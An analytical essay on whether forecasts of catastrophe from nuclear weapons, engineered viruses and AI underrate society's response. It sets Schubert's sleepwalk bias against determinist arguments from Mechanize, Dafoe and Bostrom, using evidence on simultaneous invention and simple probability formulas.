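# Technological determinism and social response in forecasts of catastrophic technology

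## The question and the terms needed

A forecast of technological catastrophe is an estimate of how likely a new technology is to cause a disaster on the scale of a country or the whole world. The usual subjects are nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and artificial intelligence (AI). The estimate depends partly on the technology and partly on what voters, governments, companies and scientists do once they see the danger. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argued that forecasters too often predict that others will sleepwalk into a disaster, an error he called sleepwalk bias. His examples include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental collapse and exhausted resources, and Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when their clocks reached the year 2000. Schubert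 thought that in most of these cases a catastrophe could have happened, and people worked hard enough to prevent it.

Schubert's claim is about averages. He thought observers expect people to sleepwalk more often than they do, but he accepted that it sometimes happens, and gave the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis as examples. He concluded that people who worry about existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity, have some reason to worry a little less, though other considerations might outweigh that reason. He also warned against using the argument as an excuse to do less about the risks.

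A rival view holds that it hardly matters whether people are paying attention. If a technology makes its owners much richer or stronger, somebody will build it, and anyone who abstains will fall behind. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), writing for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human work, argued that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". They compared civilization to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They welcome the future they expect, but their reasoning would apply equally to a technology that frightened everybody, as long as it gave its owners a large and quick advantage.

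### Technological determinism and social shaping

Technological determinism is a family of views that combine two claims: technology develops largely by its own logic, and it shapes society more than society shapes it. Karl Marx gave the most famous version of the second claim when he wrote that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) asked whether technology follows a fixed sequence and whether a given technology imposes a particular social order. Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx returned to the question in 1994 in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of thirteen essays that compare determinist models with a wide range of historical cases.

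Strong determinism holds that human choice affects the timing of a technology and very little else. Barnett and colleagues take this position "to a first approximation". Weak determinism holds that nature and existing knowledge limit what people can build next, and that a widely used technology pushes society in some directions rather than others. In this view, society still decides how much effort to put into invention, where to apply the results and what rules to set for them.

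Heilbroner settled on the weak form, which he called "soft determinism", a phrase from William James. He believed that technology develops in a sequence. Nobody could have moved to the steam-mill without first passing through the age of the hand-mill, because building a working steam engine requires some knowledge of how steam behaves and the ability to cast large iron cylinders accurately. As evidence, he noted that inventors often reach the same result at the same time, that technology seldom makes sudden leaps, and that scientists can say in general terms what will be possible in twenty-five or fifty years. He acknowledged that this fell well short of proof and that he knew of no empirical studies on the matter. He also corrected Marx's account of the social effects, saying that the steam-mill gives society the industrial manager rather than the industrial capitalist, since the Soviet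 Union had much the same machines as the capitalist countries but a different political system.

Heilbroner's last point matters most for forecasting. He thought determinism was a problem of a particular period, when markets and science had unleashed technical change but the institutions for controlling it were still rudimentary. If he was right, technology's influence on society varies with the strength of those institutions, and a forecaster has to determine how strong that influence is in each case.

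The opposing view, called social shaping, is that politics, culture, markets and law decide which technologies people build and how they use them. *The social construction of facts and artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) gives a standard example, the development of the bicycle. Early riders had high-wheeled machines, which women and elderly men considered unsafe. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, by Rosen, summarises the case: these two groups and racing cyclists were crucial to what followed, and over nineteen years the design settled into the familiar one, with low wheels, a chain driving the rear wheel, a diamond frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker argue that different groups wanted different things from the machine and that the winning design depended on who they were, though in hindsight it can easily look like the discovery of the correct bicycle.

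Even in Marx's example of the mill, feudal lords may have shaped the choice of technology rather than been produced by it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in his essay on Marx and the machine, cites work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could extract dues more easily at central watermills.

Most specialists now lean towards social shaping. The publisher's summary of the Smith and Marx collection reports that historians who look closely at the origins of technologies generally find that they are social products, open to democratic control. Public debate has moved towards determinism. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) takes the American senator Bernie Sanders as its main example. In a lecture on AI and jobs in October 2025, he treated the technology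 as an outside force to which people can only adapt, although he made many proposals for how they should. The specialists' consensus does not settle much about catastrophe, though. The bicycle case shows people choosing between designs for something many of them wanted, rather than a society deciding to go without a valuable invention.

Social shaping covers every influence that people have on technology, including fashion and the price of labour. Forecasts of disaster depend on a narrower category, the social response, which is everything people do because they perceive a danger. It includes protest, professional norms, company decisions, and changes in what people buy or invest in, as well as laws and treaties, so a forecaster who looks only for new laws will miss most of it. The women and elderly men who distrusted the high-wheeled bicycle were part of a social response on a small scale.

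### Predictions, warnings and conditional forecasts

Much of the argument over gloomy forecasts comes from confusing predictions, warnings and conditional forecasts. A prediction is a statement of what will happen, all things considered; Schubert's test is what the speaker would bet on. A warning is a statement of what will happen unless people act, and a conditional forecast is a statement of what will happen if a particular response does or does not occur. For a laboratory method that would let a small group make a dangerous virus, the prediction might be "there is a 20 per cent chance that this method causes a pandemic by 2040", the warning "this method will probably cause a pandemic by 2040 unless governments control it", and the conditional forecast "the chance is 80 per cent if governments do nothing, and 5 per cent if they make every seller of synthetic DNA screen its orders".

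The numbers are invented, but they fit together, and it is worth seeing how. Write D for the disaster and R for the response. Then

P(D) = P(R) × P(D if R) + P(not R) × P(D if not R).

Somebody who thinks it 80 per cent likely that governments will impose the screening gets 0.8 × 5 per cent plus 0.2 × 80 per cent, which is 20 per cent. A colleague who agrees entirely about the virus but gives governments only an even chance of acting gets 42.5 per cent. They disagree about politics, though a newspaper reader would think they disagree about biology. Real responses can be partial, late or badly aimed, so a serious conditional forecast would need several branches.

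In these terms, sleepwalk bias means setting P(R) too low. A forecaster can also leave out P(R) and hold the response fixed, either at its present level or at zero. This produces a baseline forecast, which is legitimate but misleading if read as a prediction. Schubert thought that people constantly switch between predictions and warnings, often without noticing, and that the mixture looks too pessimistic when judged purely as prediction.

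The difference also affects how to score a forecast afterwards. Suppose governments bring in the screening and 2040 passes without a pandemic. This outcome doesn't test the warning or the half of the conditional forecast that assumed no action, because both depended on governments not acting. The 20 per cent prediction would score reasonably well, and a 90 per cent prediction would score badly, even if it had done good by frightening people into action.

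*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay on the Unfolding Atlas newsletter, recommends conditional forecasts as a solution, since they let a scientist describe the danger of doing nothing without pretending that nothing will be done. The essay also suggests that unstated conditions may explain some of the wide spread in estimates of AI risk, with one person assuming strict regulation and heavy spending on safety by companies while another assumes neither. This is a conjecture with no survey behind it, but it would be easy to check by asking the forecasters what they were assuming.

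### Will it be built, and will it do the harm?

Schubert and the determinists are mostly answering different questions, although they can seem to contradict each other. One question is whether a technology will be built at all, and the other is whether the harm it could do will occur. A person can be a determinist about the building without being one about the harm, and at least one prominent writer seems to hold this position.

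Two years before he co-wrote the Mechanize essay, Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, criticized stories about AI disaster for assuming that people won't pay attention, and predicted that governments would regulate AI more strictly as it became more capable. He may have changed his mind about some of this since, but the two positions are compatible. The Mechanize essay allows that people may manage to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, and denies only that they can forgo it. Some people hold the reverse combination of views. They think AI is so hard to make safe that no ordinary regulation would be enough, and conclude that the world should stop building it. They are pessimistic about the harm, but to ask the world to stop, they must believe that building AI is at least partly a choice.

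The two disputes are connected. Competition might force a company to build a technology and also put it at a disadvantage for building carefully, if care takes money and time that its rivals don't spend. Where that happens, determinism about whether the technology is built extends to whether it causes harm. Whether it happens has to be established for particular industries and rivalries, because it doesn't follow from the general doctrine. Timing also connects the disputes. A ten-year delay matters little to a strong determinist, since the technology still gets built, but it could determine whether the harm occurs, because the first condition Schubert lists as making sleepwalking more likely is a catastrophe that arrives too fast for anyone to react.

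Like Heilbroner, Barnett and colleagues rely on simultaneous invention as evidence about whether a technology will be built. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. This is good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one person, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have refused it, because hardly anyone was trying to stop aluminium. The informative cases are those in which actors could build something, had strong reason to want it, and faced serious pressure not to build it.

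Barnett and colleagues accept roughly this kind of test. They set aside the near-abandonment of nuclear power in the United States because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They concede that human cloning appears to be a counterexample, but discount it because its benefits would take many decades to arrive and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

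Each of these moves is reasonable on its own, but together they let a determinist answer any objection. In *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the essay, Luke Drago calls the position unfalsifiable, because a determinist can always say that a technology people declined to develop was not decisively useful. One of his counterexamples is that Mesoamerican societies put wheels on toys but never on carts. This counts against the idea that every society finds the one efficient solution, but it is less useful as evidence about competition, because no neighbouring society had carts either. His example of renewable energy is better evidence that societies can steer technology, because governments funded it during the years when it could not compete. But they were speeding up a substitute, which is easier than giving up a technology that has no substitute.

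Before looking at the cases, we need to settle how large the advantage seemed to people at the time and how many years of abstention would count against the theory. We also need to decide beforehand which societies to include. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas grants that recent history is the better guide to modern technology, but he objects to excluding awkward premodern cases as not properly technological, because none of the usual criteria draws a defensible line.

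Evidence on the harm is harder to find. A disaster may not have happened because the response worked, because the danger was never real, or because of luck. Readers raised this problem in the comments on Schubert's post. One cited the absence of nuclear war as proof that humanity avoids the disasters it can foresee. Another replied that decades of standoff, several near-launches and the unexpected collapse of the Soviet Union hardly amounted to finding a way out. Others listed disasters that people failed to prevent, including the sinking of the *Titanic*, where lifeboats left partly empty even though the ship took more than two and a half hours to sink.

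Either side could keep adding to lists like these indefinitely. One commenter suggested gathering a representative sample of predictions and warnings and checking how they turned out, but said this would be hard. Counting hits and misses would not be enough, because researchers would also have to establish whether the danger in each case was real, whether people acted because of it, and whether their actions reduced the harm. A case that meets all three conditions supports Schubert. A case in which people saw the danger and made a serious effort to prevent the harm, but suffered it anyway, counts against optimism about the social response.

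## Why a dangerous technology might be built whatever people want

A determinist can accept everything Schubert says about how people react to danger and still expect them to build the dangerous thing. The determinist argues that once the knowledge, materials and tools for an invention are available, several groups can make it, so one group's refusal does little to prevent it. Those who adopt the invention grow richer or stronger, and those who abstain fall behind until they either copy the adopters or lose their resources to them. Nobody has to be ignorant or reckless for this to happen. A government can fear a weapon, prefer a world without it, and build it anyway because it expects a rival to do the same.

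People often take evidence for one step of the argument as evidence for the whole argument. A count of independent inventions can show that someone else would have invented a technology, but not that a country without it will suffer, because that depends on the country's rivals.

### How competition does the selecting

The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed the argument about rivals in his doctoral research in the early 2010s. He calls the theory military–economic adaptationism. He argues that military and economic competition limits the paths that technology and the institutions around it can take. He explained the theory again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, when he was directing a safety and governance team at the AI company Google DeepMind.

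Dafoe went to graduate school to explain long historical trends, such as the growth in civilizations' energy use and in travel speed. His department told him that this was technological determinism and that nobody serious believed it. He came to think that the label covers several claims that people can accept or reject separately. The easiest to accept is that people pursue political ends through design, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards so that cavalry could reach riots quickly. Another is that large systems acquire momentum. Once Americans had built spread-out cities around the car, they could not easily go back to walking. Langdon Winner, a theorist of technology, stressed unintended consequences, which can push a society in directions nobody chose. Older writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul went furthest, describing technology almost as an agent that people serve.

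Dafoe wanted to explain the trends that had impressed Mumford and Ellul without positing an agent behind them. Critics of determinism often said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A small group can live however it likes, with whatever tools it likes, but if it wants its way of life to last or spread, it needs resources that other groups also want. Over a long enough period it will also meet an armed neighbour. In his thesis Dafoe placed selection by the natural environment above both economic and military competition, since a society can withstand every rival and still be unable to sustain itself on its land. Cultural and psychological selection happens at a lower level, where people really do choose. He regards his theory as a special case of a broader one, sociotechnical selectionism, which also covers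 cases in which culture or politics decides the outcome.

Dafoe uses this to explain why scholars disagree. Researchers who study particular workshops and design disputes usually conclude that individuals and ideas made the difference, while those who study whole civilizations over centuries usually find patterns that nobody intended. Dafoe thinks both can be right at their own scale. Almost every state goes to war at some point, but war is rare in any one engineer's life, so a historian who follows the engineer will hardly ever see it influence technology. He compares this to the study of waves, where wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on the water but not the tides. The bicycle riders whom Pinch and Bijker described were choosing between designs at a scale where no foreign power cared about the result.

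Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for up to 250 years, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths and paid them not to make guns. By Dafoe's account, the Japanese forgot how to make them. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. After some fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. By the Second World War, Japan could fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

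The argument requires only that Japan fell so far behind that foreigners could dictate terms to it, which they did. Some gunsmiths could still have known their trade. But the restraint lasted about two centuries, which a determinist can call a delay, while anyone forecasting a disaster within the next thirty years would have to call it a success. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, pointed out that Japan had this freedom because it was surrounded by sea, and that a people on the Asian steppe would have felt the threat of invasion much sooner.

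Societies that rivals cannot easily reach therefore face little pressure to adopt a technology. The pressure also weakens when war becomes rare. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, though he thinks appeals to national security still influence domestic politics. There is also little pressure to adopt a technology if its advantage is small or takes generations to appear. And if every serious rival abstains, because of a treaty or a shared horror of the technology, abstaining puts none of them at a disadvantage. Dafoe notes that the world shares much more of a common culture than it did a century ago, which ought to make such agreement somewhat easier.

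Catastrophic technologies raise a further difficulty for the theory, because competition rewards a technology if its owner gains from it. Where the disaster would destroy the owner along with everybody else, the technology offers no lasting advantage, and only a mistaken belief in one could keep a race going. Dafoe's theory allows for this because he thinks most competition works through anticipation. Governments imagine the war they might lose and reform before it comes, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of learning from crashes. He calls this vicarious selection, a term he took from a historian of aviation. A rumour about a rival's programme can therefore have the same effect as the programme. Vicarious selection makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, as Dafoe concedes, since an observer could just as well attribute the reforms to an ideology of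 capitalism or military greatness.

### How often do several people make the same invention?

The claim that somebody else would have built a given technology rests mainly on simultaneous invention. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), writes that the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 examples in 1961 and noticed that many earlier scholars had independently discovered the phenomenon itself. The psychologist Dean Simonton later pooled several lists and counted 1,546 cases, according to Kelly (2010). Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once need explaining.

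Lists like these show that independent invention happens, but not how often. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies that try to estimate the rate. The oldest it discusses is Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics. Of these, 63 per cent said that another researcher had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened with their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

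Hill and Stein had better data, from biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. These biologists normally deposit their models in a shared database before publication, so the database records rival teams even when one publishes first. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in articles on evolutionary medicine. Of the 3,488 words that lasted, 197, or 5.6 per cent, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 5.6 per cent is too high, because the same author may have written both papers, and he prefers 2 to 3 per cent.

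Other methods give much lower rates of simultaneous discovery. Bikard searched a database of 29.3 million papers for pairs that later papers regularly cite together, and found 10,927. His method misses papers with few citations, so the true rate must be higher. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply, and the patent office ruled on disputes. Researchers counted 1,329 rulings from 1998 to 2014, against roughly 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of about 0.02 per cent.

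What matters for determinism is whether somebody would have made a missed discovery later. If p is the chance in any year that somebody makes it, and p stays constant, then

P(nobody makes it in n years) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2 to 3 per cent, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. So an ordinary idea that is dropped is more likely than not to stay dropped for two decades, which is nearly the opposite of what Merton believed.

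Important ideas are less likely to go undiscovered, because more people are looking for them. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein would attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting work, and found that the promising ones drew many more teams. The busiest cluster of proteins had nearly fifty times as many submissions as the median one. Clancy supposes, for illustration, that somebody else might have a 10 per cent chance each year of making an important discovery. The chance that nobody makes it within twenty years is then only 12 per cent. It would take about seven years to reach even odds of discovery, compared with about 27 years if the annual chance were 2.5 per cent. Clancy concludes that the main body of knowledge is robust, but that minor discoveries are more easily missed, as are those whose importance only becomes clear afterwards.

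Many of the technologies that people fear most belong to the trunk, because people fear them for the power they can foresee. The same foresight attracts competing inventors and alerts opponents. The Soviet atomic bomb, for example, came four years after the American one, and Bostrom reports in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that it would have taken only another year or two without spies. However, the Soviet scientists had a large advantage over a truly independent inventor, because they knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built.

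Wars have also isolated scientists from one another, creating something like an experiment. After 1914 scientists on opposite sides largely lost access to each other's journals, and judging by the titles of their papers, their subjects grew a little further apart each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years stuck on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively. Yet Clancy doubts that renewed contact after 1990 transformed the quality of mathematics. The most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or both sides may have found them.

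The evidence supports the claim that a conspicuous invention, once feasible, will probably come within years rather than generations, though hardly anybody was trying to stop these discoveries, as with aluminium smelting. It is much weaker evidence about whether an invention will be used, because invention does not settle adoption. Bikard, writing for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, recommends studying twin discoveries because one twin may flourish while the other goes nowhere, having appeared in the wrong place or at the wrong moment.

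Clancy takes a position between the two camps in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*. Technology could have developed differently, because existing ideas can be combined in an enormous number of ways, people explore those combinations haphazardly, and a design that gets an early lead tends to keep it. But useful combinations may be few, and researchers can reach the same regularities of nature by many routes, which makes it more likely that the same technologies would appear anyway. Clancy expects policy to have a large effect on when technologies arrive, in what order and in what detailed form, but suspects that the major kinds will be invented eventually.

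### The Mechanize essay and its critics

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil used these materials to argue for automating all human work as soon as possible. They have an interest in that conclusion because their company, Mechanize, sells automation, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Luke Drago, their most thorough critic, also has an interest in the debate, as he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to help individual workers compete.

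Barnett and colleagues start from the premise that people discover the "tech tree", the order in which one technology makes the next possible, rather than design it. As evidence, they cite simultaneous invention and a recent example of how quickly people build a technology once it becomes possible. They infer from the revenues of the chip company Nvidia that the computing power needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Dafoe made a similar point about AI in general to 80,000 Hours. He said that researchers had the basic methods long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful, and that once any doctoral student could afford the experiments, somebody was bound to find out what the methods could do.

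That is decent evidence about timing. Their other argument, from isolated civilizations, is weaker. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated farming, cities on a grid, a bureaucracy and a standing army, although his ancestors and the Aztecs' had been out of contact for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Drago replies with cases that don't fit this pattern. An ancient Greek workshop made a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years, and large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state.

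Drago's best-known case is Mesoamerica, where people made wheeled toys but no carts. The usual explanation is that the region had no suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people could have used handcarts or wheelbarrows on the good roads the Maya built, and that the Incas in South America used llamas to carry loads but never to pull anything. Even if he is right, the case does not contradict Dafoe's version of determinism, because Dafoe expects inefficient habits to survive wherever no rival takes advantage of them.

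In *No True Scotland*, Maas examines the grounds on which a determinist might dismiss all of these as stories about premodern people. Some people identify a real technological civilization by its trappings, such as stone monuments and standing armies. Maas points out that this makes convergence true by definition, and the objection applies closely to the list of things Cortés found. Others look for lasting art, which favours societies that built in stone. In the second century the Kushan people built wooden towers at Peshawar taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning eventually burned them down. Counting only the societies that treated their people best would exclude the technologies of oppressive ones, and counting only those that outlasted their rivals introduces survivorship bias.

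Maas takes more seriously the idea that only developments leading to the industrial revolution count. He quotes a later essay by Heilbroner, who thought that technical change before capitalism was more a matter of chance because no "economic force field" guided it. Maas objects that historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so nobody can say which earlier choices led to it. He would admit all the premodern cases and weigh each on its merits. That seems right, provided the same rule applies to evidence for and against determinism. Anyone who dismisses the missing carts of Mesoamerica as too remote to count against determinism must also dismiss the grid plan of the Aztec capital as evidence for it.

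The next premise is that bans only delay a technology. Barnett and colleagues cite the Catholic monarchies that censored printing and failed to stop Protestantism, the British ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which collapsed within five years. But the list has the same defect as Ogburn and Thomas's, because it doesn't count the bans that held. The British and American bans were also attempts by one country to keep a technology from others, who wanted it and saw no danger in it. Neither shows how a ban would fare if most of the world's governments supported it out of fear.

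Drago's charge that the whole position is unfalsifiable is strongest when the premises are compared. Barnett and colleagues first say that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later limit the claim to technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago is right that this is a retreat, and that the claim becomes circular if "overwhelming" just means "somebody built it". The narrower claim would be testable if determinists named the technologies in advance, and Barnett and colleagues deserve some credit for doing so with AI.

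Their practical advice doesn't follow from the premises. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it, which concedes that people can change the date. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, calls it a fallacy to argue that because something will happen eventually, we might as well do it today. He suggests attaching a number of years to every claim of inevitability. "Somebody will build this within ten years whatever we do" is a much stronger claim than "somebody will build this", and evidence for the weaker claim does little to support the stronger one.

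Borretti also questions whether enough groups can build advanced AI to make refusal futile. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city and both spending hundreds of billions of dollars. He leaves out Google DeepMind, and he treats China as a competitor elsewhere, but his general point holds with both included. Suppose each able group has a 3 per cent chance of building a dangerous technology and they decide independently. With a hundred groups, the chance that at least one builds it is 95 per cent. With three groups, it is 9 per cent. In practice rivals don't decide independently, since one that starts will alarm the others and a treaty may hold them all back. Costs also tend to fall, as Dafoe's point about doctoral students implies, so a technology that only a few companies can afford this year may be within reach of hundreds later. Restraint is therefore easiest early,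 although the danger is also hardest to demonstrate then.

### Does restraint work only where substitutes exist?

The Mechanize essay's most useful claim is about substitutes, and it would explain why Americans could turn away from nuclear power while many governments built nuclear weapons. But the evidence is a single contrast between two technologies that differ in several ways. Nuclear power, unlike a weapon, had to compete in a market, where its own costs counted against it.

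The weapons half of the contrast is also less clear than it looks. Borretti recalls that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted nuclear weapons, and Bostrom counts only nine states that have them. A determinist could answer that these countries had a substitute for the bomb in a powerful ally or a peaceful region. That may well be true, but if an alliance counts as a substitute, it is hard to think of a technology that has none, and the determinist's claim no longer rules anything out.

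Drago's example of renewable energy raises a different problem, because people can create substitutes. Even if restraint depends on having a substitute, a society that sees a danger coming can fund one in advance. In his interview, Dafoe considers this strategy along with safety devices and countermeasures that engineers could have ready early, such as a seat belt invented before the car. He supports such efforts and counts the whole field of AI safety among them, but he doubts that they often succeed. A planner has to see two workable paths where others have seen only one, even though the market pays well for such foresight, and then predict the consequences of each. He also suspects that many supposedly lost alternatives were simply worse.

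Barnett and colleagues explain the restraint on human cloning by its slow benefits, so substitutes cannot account for every case of restraint. Together, their two explanations imply that restraint gets harder as a technology's advantage over the next best option grows and as that advantage arrives sooner. The size and timing of the advantage can be estimated beforehand, at least roughly, and doing so would answer much of the complaint about falsifiability. Neither Barnett and colleagues nor Drago attempt these estimates.

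They do disagree about where AI would fall on such a scale. Barnett and colleagues point out that a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to push it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that, in the long run, tools that assist workers are no substitute for machines that replace them. Drago thinks the assisting tools could stay competitive because they have more individual customers, whose use would help developers improve them quickly, much as mass production made solar panels cheap. He admits that he can't guarantee this. The past cases don't settle the dispute, which is about future costs.

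### Bostrom's conjecture and the semi-anarchic world

The most general form of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. As EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states it, humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, if scientific and technological efforts continue. Another version covers only important basic capabilities, which is easier to believe and closer to what Clancy found. The conjecture gives no date. It also concerns what people will be able to do, so someone could accept it and still expect them to leave a capability unused.

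The proviso that development efforts continue matters because they might stop. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* groups possible futures under extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Extinction would end the efforts, and each collapse would at least interrupt them.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death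 of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do what nearly everybody condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

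Competition of the kind Dafoe describes is only one way such a world could be devastated. It drives what Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so, for example because whoever strikes first in a nuclear war survives. In Type-2b, many people each do a little damage, as with a much more severe version of global warming. Type-0 is an accident that nobody foresaw and that even well-coordinated leaders would have risked. Type-1 is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people are enough. Bostrom illustrates it by imagining that Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anybody could set one off with glass, metal and a battery. Devastation would then have required no rivalry, and could have happened even though the vast majority of people wanted the bomb left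 alone.

The real Szilard had to persuade governments that the danger was serious, and he succeeded. He and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, and the American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. For officials who took the warning seriously, the obvious protection against an enemy's bomb was a bomb of their own. Many of the scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would build one first, but they continued after Germany's defeat. This history counts against the hope that attention to a danger will produce restraint.

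Bostrom lists four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, establishing very effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He sees little promise in the first two. Halting technology in general would mean stopping inventive activity almost everywhere. He considers this unrealistic and, if it were possible, an existential catastrophe in itself. The other two would require surveillance and world governance on an unprecedented scale.

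Bostrom's pessimism depends on holding governance near its present level while technology advances. That is a legitimate way to state a hypothesis, and he isn't predicting devastation, since he makes it conditional on the world staying semi-anarchic. His urn metaphor is less neutral, because it suggests that people draw inventions blindly and one at a time, and that governance matters only once a ball is out. Governments and companies choose which research to fund, and they usually have some idea of what it might produce. Bostrom also says that humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than careful technology policy. Schubert would want evidence for that, but evidence is hard to obtain for either view. Better treaties and stronger norms would presumably reduce Type-2 risks gradually. Partial success would help much less with Type-1 risks, because even if a response deterred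 all but a few hundred people, those remaining could still be enough to destroy hundreds of cities.

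## How forecasts leave out the social response

Forecasters often leave out the chance that people will act. The formula from the virus example, which weights the risk with and without a response by the chance of each, shows how much this matters. Suppose an expert thinks a technology has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without an effective response and a 5 per cent chance with one. The overall risk could then be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent, depending on how likely an effective response is.

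If an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.05 with an effective social response and 0.5 without one, the overall chance depends on how likely that response is. A 60 per cent chance of an effective response gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23, while a 20 per cent chance gives 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.41. A baseline forecast that assumes no response gives 0.5.

Rearranging the formula gives the size of the error directly. Write b for the risk without an effective response, r for the risk with one, and q for the chance of getting one. Then

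P(catastrophe) = b − q × (b − r).

Treating a baseline forecast as a prediction therefore overstates the risk by q × (b − r), which is 27 percentage points in the optimistic case and 9 in the pessimistic one. If the best available response would only lower the risk from 50 to 45 per cent, leaving it out overstates the risk by 3 points when q is 60 per cent. A determinist who expects competition to defeat every attempt at restraint thinks q is close to zero, and can reasonably use the baseline as a prediction.

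The probability of an "effective" response depends on both whether governments will act and whether their measures will work. A forecaster who puts it at 60 per cent might see an 80 per cent chance that governments act and a 75 per cent chance that their measures work. Another who also sees an 80 per cent chance of action, but only a 25 per cent chance that the measures work, arrives at 20 per cent. The two forecasters agree about how society will react but disagree about how hard the problem is.

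The estimate of b can also be wrong, and a forecast that is too gloomy for that reason is no evidence of sleepwalk bias.

### Why forecasters underestimate the response

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert suggests two main reasons why forecasts leave out the social response. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. Predicting their response requires some knowledge of parliaments, markets and public opinion. The other is the habit of phrasing warnings as predictions, perhaps because the blunter statement is more likely to make people act.

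A forecaster who extrapolated because it was easier has misjudged what is likely to happen and should lower the estimate. A forecaster who phrased a warning as a prediction may have a good estimate in mind, and only needs to say that the prediction assumes society doesn't respond.

Schubert thinks people who study existential risk may share the bias, since it seems common, but that they have thought about the subject for a long time and may have corrected for it, or even overcorrected. After reading the comments on his post, he added that sleepwalking is more likely when a disaster arrives too fast, when it is hard to observe, when voters find it less pressing than their immediate concerns, when conflicts or free-riding block cooperation, or when the problem proves technically harder than people first thought.

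He also guessed that forecasters expect much the same amount of sleepwalking whether or not these conditions hold, when the real amount varies widely. If he is right, lowering every gloomy forecast by the same fraction would improve forecasts of slow and visible dangers but worsen forecasts of fast or hidden ones.

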